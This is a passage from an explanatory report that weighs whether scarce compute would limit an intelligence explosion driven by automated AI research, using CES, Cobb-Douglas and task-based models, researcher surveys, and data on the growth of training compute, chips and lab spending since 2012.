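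The main evidence that smarter researchers could make up for scarce compute is a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone is as good as its best employee and one where everyone is as good as its median employee. The median answer was that research would be 6.25 times as fast in the first version. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. The median for "research taste" alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, was 3.25.

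A real company already has some of its best people, so bringing everyone up to their level would achieve less than the full factor of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it would achieve half the gain on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.5 (the square root of 6.25). The survey is weak evidence about compute because it covered a selected group of only eight friends, and nobody has run either version of the company. The best researchers may also get more compute than their colleagues, which would explain some of their apparent advantage.

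Even so, research taste matters for the argument because it raises the value of compute as well as labour. If a laboratory learns q times as much from each unit of compute, K in the CES function becomes qK, and the ceiling rises by a factor of q. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7. Bringing everyone's research taste up to the best human level would multiply that ceiling by the square root of 3.25, or about 1.8, raising it to about 10. Researchers with better taste than any human would raise it further.

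Kokotajlo and Lifland make the same point against Amdahl's law. If people spend half their time implementing experiments and nobody can speed that up, the law seems to limit progress to twice its current rate. But an AI that chose much more valuable experiments could more than double the rate, because each experiment would contribute more. This works only while there are better experiments to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland think taste alone could improve a thousandfold or more beyond the best humans, because they see no sign of diminishing returns among the best people. The interviewee who thought noise limits how well anyone can choose experiments would expect far less improvement.

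Their figure of 25 for AI researchers comes from combining these estimates in two ways. One starts with the sevenfold gain from speed, multiplies it by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for quality, then roughly halves it because the copies would share blind spots, giving 26. The other starts with the average guess of 5 from Forethought's interviews, doubles it because about half of AI progress comes from growing training compute, and multiplies by 2.5 for quality, giving 24. Both calculations use the same 2.5 from the same eight people, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

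### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much a laboratory would lose if its staff were fewer, slower and less able. They argue that the answer should guide expectations about how much it would gain from more, faster and better staff. They compare three companies with the same total compute, measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

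| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
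| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp stands for a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 copies that each think 50 times as fast as a person. SlowCorp's staff get only a week of thinking done while its chips do a year's work.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, so it should speed up progress by at least about 10 times, and his best guess is 20 times. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster, has to explain why the benefits of better labour run out at almost exactly the level of today's researchers.

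The post discusses several reasons why the two steps might differ. Large teams duplicate more work than small ones, so Greenblatt makes AutomatedCorp's workforce 50 times larger than NormalCorp's but SlowCorp's only 5 times smaller, and treats each change as worth a factor of about 3. A week is also an awkwardly short time for people to start and finish a piece of work. And a company may depend most on its few best researchers. SlowCorp loses them, while AutomatedCorp mainly improves the rest.

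The most serious objection comes from complementarity itself. Greenblatt compares it to growing wheat on a fixed area of land. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would harvest far less, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help. The CES function can show how much this matters. If we leave out the quality of the staff, SlowCorp has about 150 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 150 times more. With equal weights, this gives:

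| ρ | SlowCorp's output | AutomatedCorp's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 of NormalCorp's | 12 times NormalCorp's |
| −0.2 | 1/22 | 6.7 times |
| −0.4 | 1/36 | 4.1 times |

A sceptic who believes in strong complementarity should therefore expect SlowCorp to do even worse than Greenblatt expects, and can still expect little from AutomatedCorp. The choice between the rows depends on whether today's laboratories are near the point where extra labour stops helping, and the intuition that SlowCorp would be crippled does not help to settle that.

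Greenblatt doubts the conclusion that better researchers would make little difference. He imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same chips. They could run the same thought experiment, with SlowCorp as their normal company, and reach that conclusion too. They would be wrong, and people might be making the same mistake. He also argues that the enormous growth in compute since 2012 makes it unlikely that labour and compute are useful only in a narrow range of proportions.

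A laboratory can partly check whether it is in the aliens' position, because the aliens would have little use for more chips. With ρ = −0.4, an extra 1% of compute would raise SlowCorp's output by 0.12%, compared with 0.5% at NormalCorp. Real laboratories spend heavily on compute and their researchers queue for it, which suggests they are not in that position. But SlowCorp may have more use for chips than ρ = −0.4 implies. It could run automated searches over thousands of model designs, much as evolution produced intelligence through vast trial and error with no researchers. If extra chips would help SlowCorp a lot, ρ is closer to zero than −0.4.

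Readers of the post also argued that today's methods suit today's mix of people and chips. A company that suddenly had 625,000 chips per person would not know how to use them, and its training runs would normally take longer than the one week it has. A company that had always worked this way would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs to finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than the thought experiment suggests, so readers who picture the unprepared company will expect too much from AutomatedCorp. However, AutomatedCorp would have 50 years of thinking time to adapt its own methods.

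Other readers expected large numbers of AI researchers to duplicate one another's work. A thousand research groups, for example, might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. One of these readers accepted the reasoning but thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one. Even a tenfold speed-up is more than would be possible on the saturation view if ρ is as low as in manufacturing.

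### One route may be enough

Forethought calls the CES function with negative ρ a "weakest link" model, because the scarcer input limits output, and proposes a "strongest link" alternative. Researchers can improve AI in several ways, such as extrapolating from small experiments, designing better experiments, building scaffolding, or using a model's output to train its successor. Each may depend on compute to a different degree and so have its own ρ. A laboratory with abundant labour would concentrate on the route that depended least on compute, and the saturation view would hold only if a shortage of compute blocked every route.

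Forethought considers a limiting case in which an unlimited number of AI researchers do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, so that thought completely replaces the experiment. This implies that, in principle, ρ cannot stay negative however much research labour is added. Forethought says this would not be feasible in practice. It also would not solve a shortage of chips, because AI researchers run on chips too, and working through a training run in thought would take far more computation than the run itself.

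Every practical route on Forethought's list uses some of the same scarce compute, though the amounts differ greatly. The routes are therefore less independent of compute than the argument requires. Denain and Wu count producing training data with AI models as one of the main uses of research compute. A laboratory that designs a new scaffold has to run models on many tasks to test it. Fine-tuning needs less compute, but its results depend on the underlying model, which a laboratory can replace only with a large training run. Better-designed experiments still need compute to run.

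The strongest-link argument needs a route to progress that requires little compute and has slowly diminishing returns to labour. Suppose scaffolding accounts for a twentieth of today's progress and needs no compute for experiments. If its contribution rose in proportion to labour, a workforce a thousand times larger would get 50 times today's total progress from scaffolding alone. If its contribution rose with the square root of labour, because researchers pursued the best ideas first, scaffolding would add only 1.6 times today's total. Forethought does not show that any of its candidate routes meets both requirements.

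### Forethought's estimates

Forethought bases its preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, on a judgement about the maximum speed of software progress on today's chips. It considers a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible, which rules out ρ below about −0.3, and a maximum below 30 times somewhat implausible, which rules out ρ below about −0.2. The judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers about improvements like those described above, not on a separate measurement of ρ.

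These cut-offs also assume that compute and labour have equal weights. With a compute weight of two thirds, a maximum of 10 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.18, and a maximum of 30 to about −0.12. Together, Forethought's judgement about the maximum and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of spending shares therefore imply a ρ even closer to zero.

The interviews give only partial support. With equal weights, a ρ between −0.2 and 0 implies that 900 times the labour would speed up research by a factor of 10 to 30. Only one of the five interviewees gave an overall figure clearly inside that range. Doubling their guesses to isolate software progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do, raises the average to about 10, the bottom of the range.

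The exact value of ρ within Forethought's range seems to matter sooner than Forethought suggests. It argues that the value makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but with a thousand times the labour, research effort is already three times higher at ρ = 0 than at ρ = −0.2. Still, even at ρ = −0.2, that much labour allows a tenfold acceleration, so Forethought concludes that scarce compute probably wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion from starting, but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress.

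It gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without additional hardware. Effective training compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so on fixed hardware efficiency would have to rise about 100,000-fold. At the recent rate of three- to fourfold a year, that would take eight to ten years.

Whether a laboratory could do this in one year depends on ρ and on φ, which determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table uses Charles Jones's equation with λ = 1 and the recent rate of progress. It shows the average research effort a laboratory would need over the year, and how close to zero ρ must be for the ceiling to be that high.

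| φ | Research effort needed (today = 1) | ρ must be above (γ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 10 | about −0.3 |
| 0.75 | 50 to 60 | about −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 450 to 570 | about −0.11 |
| 0 | 70,000 to 90,000 | about −0.06 |

At the bottom of Forethought's range, where the ceiling is 32, φ would have to be about 0.8 or higher. Better algorithms might lower this threshold by reducing the compute that experiments need, as Forethought expects. Otherwise, an explosion of this size needs either ρ to be very close to zero or ideas to get harder to find only slowly. A probability as low as 10% to 40% is therefore compatible with Forethought's optimism about ρ.

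Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and the probability "very tentative". It also thinks sceptics should explore one reply, which is to accept that the maximum speed is low. A sceptic who uses the manufacturing value of ρ, which Forethought rounds to −0.4, would then say that even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could not improve algorithms more than about six times faster than people do today. Some of the interviewees expected so little from 900 times the labour that this limit is less extreme than it sounds, but it is hard to reconcile with the survey of eight researchers. If raising everyone to the level of the best current employee already multiplied progress by 2.5, then adding more researchers, making them faster and giving them abilities beyond the human range could together do little more than double it again.

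## Cobb-Douglas and task-based models as middle positions

So far the extra labour has been a fixed multiple of today's, such as a thousand times as much. Once AI systems do the research, research progress also adds labour, because better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Whether this feedback loop speeds up or dies out depends on the production function and on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

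### When the loop accelerates

Whitfill and Wu count labour as the human staff, H, plus the AI copies that the inference compute can run. If we put this into Charles Jones's equation, algorithmic efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, H + A × K_inf / c)^λ

Everything except A stays fixed. After enough progress, the AI copies far outnumber the people, so H hardly matters and labour rises in proportion to A.

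Suppose A rises by 1%. Labour also rises by 1%, which raises research effort by some amount, s%. The right-hand side therefore rises by (φ + λs)%. If this is more than 1%, the speed of improvement rises faster than A, so A's percentage growth rate goes up.

If φ + λs stayed at 1.5, each doubling of efficiency would take about 71% as long as the one before. In theory, a laboratory whose first doubling took a year would finish infinitely many doublings in 3.4 years, which economists call explosive growth. If the sum stayed at 0.5, each doubling would take 41% longer than the one before, and the loop would gradually slow down.

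At today's mix of inputs, s equals labour's weight, 1 − γ. How s changes as AI labour increases depends on σ, which gives Whitfill and Wu's three conditions.

| Labour and compute | Value that s approaches | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ < 1) | 0 | φ > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 1 − γ | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If compute and labour are complements, research effort approaches its ceiling as labour grows, and extra AI researchers eventually add nothing. Growth can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Under Cobb-Douglas, extra labour always helps, but it helps less the more weight compute has. If the two are substitutes, labour eventually accounts for nearly all research effort and compute's weight no longer reduces the gain, so the feedback loop only has to overcome the growing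 difficulty of finding ideas and the duplication of effort.

These conditions describe the very long run, so they are a poor guide to shorter periods. A σ of 0.99 falls in the same row as a σ of 0, although with equal weights its ceiling is more than 10^29 times today's research effort. A laboratory would reach the physical limits of computing long before such a ceiling had any noticeable effect.

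An acceleration can also start and then stop. With equal weights, φ = 0.75, λ = 1 and AI labour initially equal to today's workforce, φ + λs starts at 1.25, so growth accelerates at first. It stops accelerating when s falls to 0.25, which brings the sum down to 1. This happens once labour has grown about 16-fold if ρ = −0.4, 243-fold if ρ = −0.2, and about 59,000-fold if ρ = −0.1. All three cases fail Whitfill and Wu's condition, but the last would still produce an enormous burst of progress.

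Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the condition for a single moment. They add up the strength of every feedback loop, including the one in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1, though a shortage of compute can later weaken the loop. They roughly estimate that to pass that threshold, AI research would have to become at least 15% more productive for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point, though it has been rising. They derive the 9% from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so the gain to research could be smaller if compute for experiments is scarce.

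### Cobb-Douglas and the return to research

The Cobb-Douglas condition is easier to compare with data when written in terms of the return to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's equation, r equals λ/(1 − φ). If labour and compute are substitutes, growth is explosive when r is above 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, (1 − γ)r must be above 1, so if the compute weight γ is two thirds, r must be above 3.

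Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways, first using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09).

Their other method uses the growth of OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. They put the continuous annual growth rate of compute spending at 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year, and that of staff at 0.85, or about 2.3-fold. With weights of 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff, research effort grew at a rate of about 1.15. They put the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency at 1.1, a tripling each year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

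Ho and Whitfill then point out that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would increase only the labour input. Under Cobb-Douglas with a compute weight of two thirds, this cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, from 1.89 to 0.63, from 1.26 to 0.42 and from 0.96 to 0.32. They conclude that the discounted returns are all below 1, which is true of the central estimates, but the top of the discounted range for language models is 1.07.

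Errors in the data could make the estimate of 0.96 for r too low or too high. Laboratories use ideas from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including academia in the measure of inputs would raise the estimate. The estimate would also be higher if reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, marked a speed-up in algorithmic progress that the average growth rate misses. However, a dollar buys more computation each year, so OpenAI's research compute grew faster than its spending, and correcting for this would lower the estimate.

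A discounted return below 1 rules out an explosion but not a large acceleration. Suppose AI systems suddenly supply 900 times today's research labour, as in Forethought's interviews, and their number then grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. The table shows the result for fixed compute, with λ = 1, a compute weight of two thirds and Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for efficiency.

| r | Discounted return | Years of normal software progress in the first year | Efficiency gain before growth falls back to today's rate |
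|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.32 | 2.7 | about 25-fold |
| 1.26 | 0.42 | 3.5 | about 140-fold |
| 1.89 | 0.63 | 5.2 | about 110,000-fold |
| 3.21 | 1.07 | 11 | growth keeps rising |

All four cases begin with the same jump to just under ten times today's speed. In the top row, the jump wears off in little more than a year. In the third row, it takes about four years, and efficiency improves in that time by as much as it would in more than ten years at today's rate. The slowdown in growth would do little to reassure a policymaker worried about those four years.

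In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also use Cobb-Douglas with fixed compute, but give labour a weight of a half. They apply λ, set at 0.6, only to the number of researchers, because faster thinking causes no duplication. Thirty times as many researchers then speed up software progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Making each of them 30 times as fast multiplies this by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of about 15. With a compute weight of two thirds, the same calculation gives about 6. After comparing this method with surveys and other estimates, they settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8.

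Their median return, 1.2, is above 1 even though they have already discounted it for fixed compute. They reach it in steps.

| Adjustment | Return after it |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
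| Returns diminish as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The two steps for fixed compute and hardware divide the return by about 2.4, fairly close to Ho and Whitfill's factor of three. The larger difference comes from the two upward steps, which together nearly triple the return. Without them, the return would be about 0.6 before the last adjustment, and the loop would die out.

The case for the first upward step is that a laboratory can use a more efficient training method to train a better model, as well as to run more copies of the old one. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings in the number of copies would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. They choose 2, because toy machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The adjustment for fine-tuning and scaffolding rests on their judgement. So even people who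 agree on Cobb-Douglas can disagree about whether progress would accelerate, because they differ on how much greater capability adds to a researcher's usefulness.

Davidson and Houlden treat the return as uncertain, between 0.4 and 3.6, and let it fall to zero as software approaches a limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its starting efficiency. In about 60% of their simulations, software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and in about 20% it compresses more than ten years into the same period. These figures refer to total AI progress, about half of which now comes from growing compute, so three years of total progress correspond to about six years of software progress.

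They call a σ of 1 an important assumption. If σ is slightly below 1, the discount grows as labour accumulates. The effect is small over a few orders of magnitude of labour but large in a forecast of ten orders of magnitude of software progress.

### When better algorithms also stretch compute

Whitfill and Wu's equation leaves out the possibility that better algorithms also make each chip-hour of experiments more productive. If a laboratory learns to train a model of a given quality with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality.

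A variant of Jones's equation allows for both effects while keeping hardware fixed. With the weights used above, and λ = 1, we can write it as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (A^a × K)^γ × (A^b × L)^(1−γ)

Here L is the fixed amount of compute that runs AI researchers. The exponent a measures how much improvements in algorithms increase the effective compute for experiments, and b measures how much they increase the output of the AI researchers. Since K and L are constant, only A changes on the right-hand side, and the equation reduces to a constant times A^(φ + γa + (1−γ)b). Growth is explosive if that exponent is above 1.

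With φ = 0, a compute weight of two thirds and b = 1, the exponent depends heavily on how much efficiency gains stretch compute. If a = 0, as in Whitfill and Wu's version, the exponent is only a third. If a = 1, so that doubling efficiency also doubles what the chips can test, the exponent is exactly 1, which puts the loop on the boundary between fizzling out and exploding.

The argument for preferring this kind of model to a CES function is that a CES function is static. It describes how much research a laboratory gets from its labour and compute at one moment, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on how discoveries change the value of those inputs over time. Even if extra labour adds little this month, this month's discoveries may make the same chips more productive next month, so a ceiling calculated at today's efficiency could rise as research proceeds.

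This is a fair objection to forecasting directly from the CES ceiling, but the question of substitution remains. The equation above multiplies powers of compute and labour, so it is a Cobb-Douglas function with σ = 1. A modeller could equally put a CES function inside Jones's equation, as Whitfill and Wu do, and let algorithms make compute more effective there too. If the inputs were complements, the one that improved more slowly would then limit growth, which would be explosive if φ plus the smaller of a and b exceeded 1. Algorithms that make compute more effective can therefore make growth explosive even when ρ is negative.

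Nobody has measured b, and no earlier technology is closely comparable, because better technology in other fields has not directly made the researchers more effective. The value of a depends on what the experiments are for. Whitfill and Wu note that if researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, better algorithms don't increase the number of tests they can run, because the largest models improve by the same factor. In that case, a would be zero. The equation also leaves out the possibility that more hardware would allow new kinds of experiment. Its exponents would fall as algorithms approached the limits of what fixed hardware can do.

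### Dividing research into tasks

All the models so far treat research labour as one quantity. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough weak researchers could substitute for strong ones. For example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

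Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do some. AI progress then consists of gains in capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and in efficiency, which is its output per unit of compute on those tasks. If a model starts to write better code with the same compute, that counts as efficiency, because the model could already write code.

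The number of human researchers, H, and the amount of inference compute are fixed. Multiplying the compute by its efficiency gives X, the AI labour available, measured in human researchers. If m is the share of tasks that only people can do, and people and AI divide the work in the best way, research output is

R = [(1 − m)^(1/σ) × X^ρ + m^(1/σ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity applies between tasks, as in Benjamin Jones's model. Tadepalli assumes it is below 1, so the tasks are complements. The formula holds as long as AI produces more on each of its tasks than people do on each of theirs. Otherwise people help with the AI's tasks too, and output is H + X.

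If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks faster and faster, but people still have to do the rest, so output approaches a ceiling of H / m^(1/(1−σ)). With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times what the people could do alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine tenths. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is H/m², the same form as Benjamin Jones's factor of 1/s².

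If only capability improves, the laboratory can use AI for more tasks, but it has to spread the same amount of AI labour over them. Output can never exceed H + X. A laboratory with 1,000 people and enough compute for the equivalent of 1,000 more cannot produce more than 2,000 researchers would, even when AI can do every task.

Sustained acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double efficiency, so that the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. It also has to more than double the ceiling set by human-only tasks. Tadepalli calls the number of times efficiency or the ceiling doubles per doubling of effort a return, and the smaller return determines whether growth accelerates in the long run.

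### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli combines four estimates to get an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of how fast training has become more efficient. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

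Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to increases in compute, which would not be available in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

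He then uses the time people took on METR's own tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond each time horizon. If the distribution of long tasks follows a power law, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work it could not do before. Because the tasks are complements, the ceiling rises much faster than the human-only share falls. Each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold, which is a capability return of 3.45.

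Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the literature.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both returns | – | – | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle because it has the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined.

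The efficiency return is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli averages is only 0.09 a year. It covers gains that do not depend on the scale of training and excludes the much larger gains that historical innovations gave only as training runs grew. Those larger gains might not continue if hardware were fixed, so the low estimate may deserve more than the one-sixth weight Tadepalli gives it. If research effort includes compute for experiments and grows at Ho and Whitfill's rate of 1.15, the efficiency return falls to 0.80, and the central case no longer produces an explosion. Tadepalli includes that rate only as the upper end of his range.

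The capability return has more room for error, but there is little data on the long tasks that matter most. The power law is fitted to only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli instead fits it to all tasks longer than an hour, the capability return drops to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

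The σ of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy. GATE's range is 0.17 to 0.83, and economists choose such values from estimates of how well capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated σ for the tasks of AI research, so he borrows a value, much as Epoch AI borrowed one from manufacturing. The value matters far less in his model, where σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty. Even if σ were 0, so that no task could make up for another, the central capability return would be about 1.35.

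Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion requires φ above 1 when inputs are complements. Tadepalli's result is compatible with this because the model leaves out compute for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the scarce input is research compute, which research always needs to the same degree, whereas in Tadepalli's it is human work, which AI increasingly takes over.

Adding it could change his conclusion. If experiments behaved like a group of tasks that AI could never take over, the share of such tasks would stop falling at some level above zero. If it stopped at a tenth, research output could never exceed about 370 times its starting level while the supply of experiments stayed fixed. So the model shows that human bottlenecks need not stop an acceleration, but it can't show the same for chip bottlenecks. It also understates what AI could do, because it counts an AI with better judgement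 than any human only as a more efficient worker.

### When automation outruns the bottlenecks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from AI laboratories to the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector also makes research in other sectors more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

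In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Tadepalli's formula helps explain why, since with σ = 0.61, halving the share of human-only tasks raises the ceiling on output about sixfold. If the share keeps halving quickly, the ceiling can rise faster than ideas get harder to find, even though the unautomated tasks still limit output at every moment.

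This result matters less to the argument about fixed chips than it seems to, because the economic loop lets research resources grow, so a laboratory would not be limited to the compute it started with. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for one in which it expands chip production. By these estimates, the two loops that increase compute look more likely to sustain acceleration than the software loop, though they also need factories and equipment.

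Time can limit the software loop even if labour and compute do not. AI systems that do research benefit from a new algorithm only after a laboratory has built it into them, which may require training a new model. Davidson and Houlden consider a variant in which laboratories use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, so that retraining can keep up with faster progress. Their broad conclusions still hold, but laboratories cannot also use that part of the gains to make models more capable.

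*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats progress as a series of such development cycles and needs no single value of σ. It uses the ratio of the strength of the feedback from one cycle to the next to the rate at which research gets harder. If the ratio is below 1, the effect of an improvement weakens from cycle to cycle. If the ratio is above 1, the effect grows, but once research is fast enough, the length of the cycle limits how quickly it grows. The ratio can be above 1 for the industry even when it is below 1 for every company, because companies use one another's improvements. A test of whether one laboratory could sustain an acceleration on its own chips may therefore miss an acceleration that several laboratories sustain together.

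## What the growth of compute since 2012 shows

Since 2012, the compute available to AI researchers has grown thousands of times more than the number of researchers. No laboratory has ever had the opposite change, with a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips. If labour and compute were strong complements, the uneven growth since 2012 should be visible in what laboratories buy.

### Training runs and chips

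Histories of recent AI usually start with AlexNet, an image-recognition model from the University of Toronto. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.7 × 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, took about a billion times as many.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
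|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| GNMT, a translation system | 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 14,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 660,000 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 billion |

AlexNet's training compute was not unusually small for its time, since another vision model from the same summer took 6 × 10^17 operations to train. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates, repeating AlexNet's training on a single chip would now take under an hour and cost less than $3.

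Training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. Its separate analysis of notable models gives 4.1-fold, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Training compute for the largest language models has grown faster, at fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, *Trends in AI*. Most of the increase came from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates account for roughly the fivefold growth.

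AI supercomputers have grown more slowly than the compute used in training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Machines with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 xAI's Colossus had 200,000. Training compute grew faster than supercomputer performance partly because companies trained models for longer.

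The world's AI chips now have more combined computing power than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

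OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that the company used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. It also estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute by then. The five developers with the most compute together probably still used less than half.

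Research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but only about half of its compute in 2025, when customers used its models much more. If we apply these shares to the year-end totals, compute for research and development grew about threefold in 2025, while total compute grew 4.5-fold.

### Staff and spending

Figures for staff cover a much shorter period. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a similar rate between 2022 and 2024. The estimates count all employees, so they would overstate the growth in researchers if the companies hired other staff, such as salespeople, faster.

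In 2026 staff numbers also stopped being a good measure of cognitive labour, because AI agents now do part of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month. The world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock market listing documents, while those for Anthropic come from press reports, so they are more speculative.

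| Company and period | Compute for research and development ($ million) | Staff ($ million) | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,900, including other costs | 59% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 48 | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 72 | 72% |

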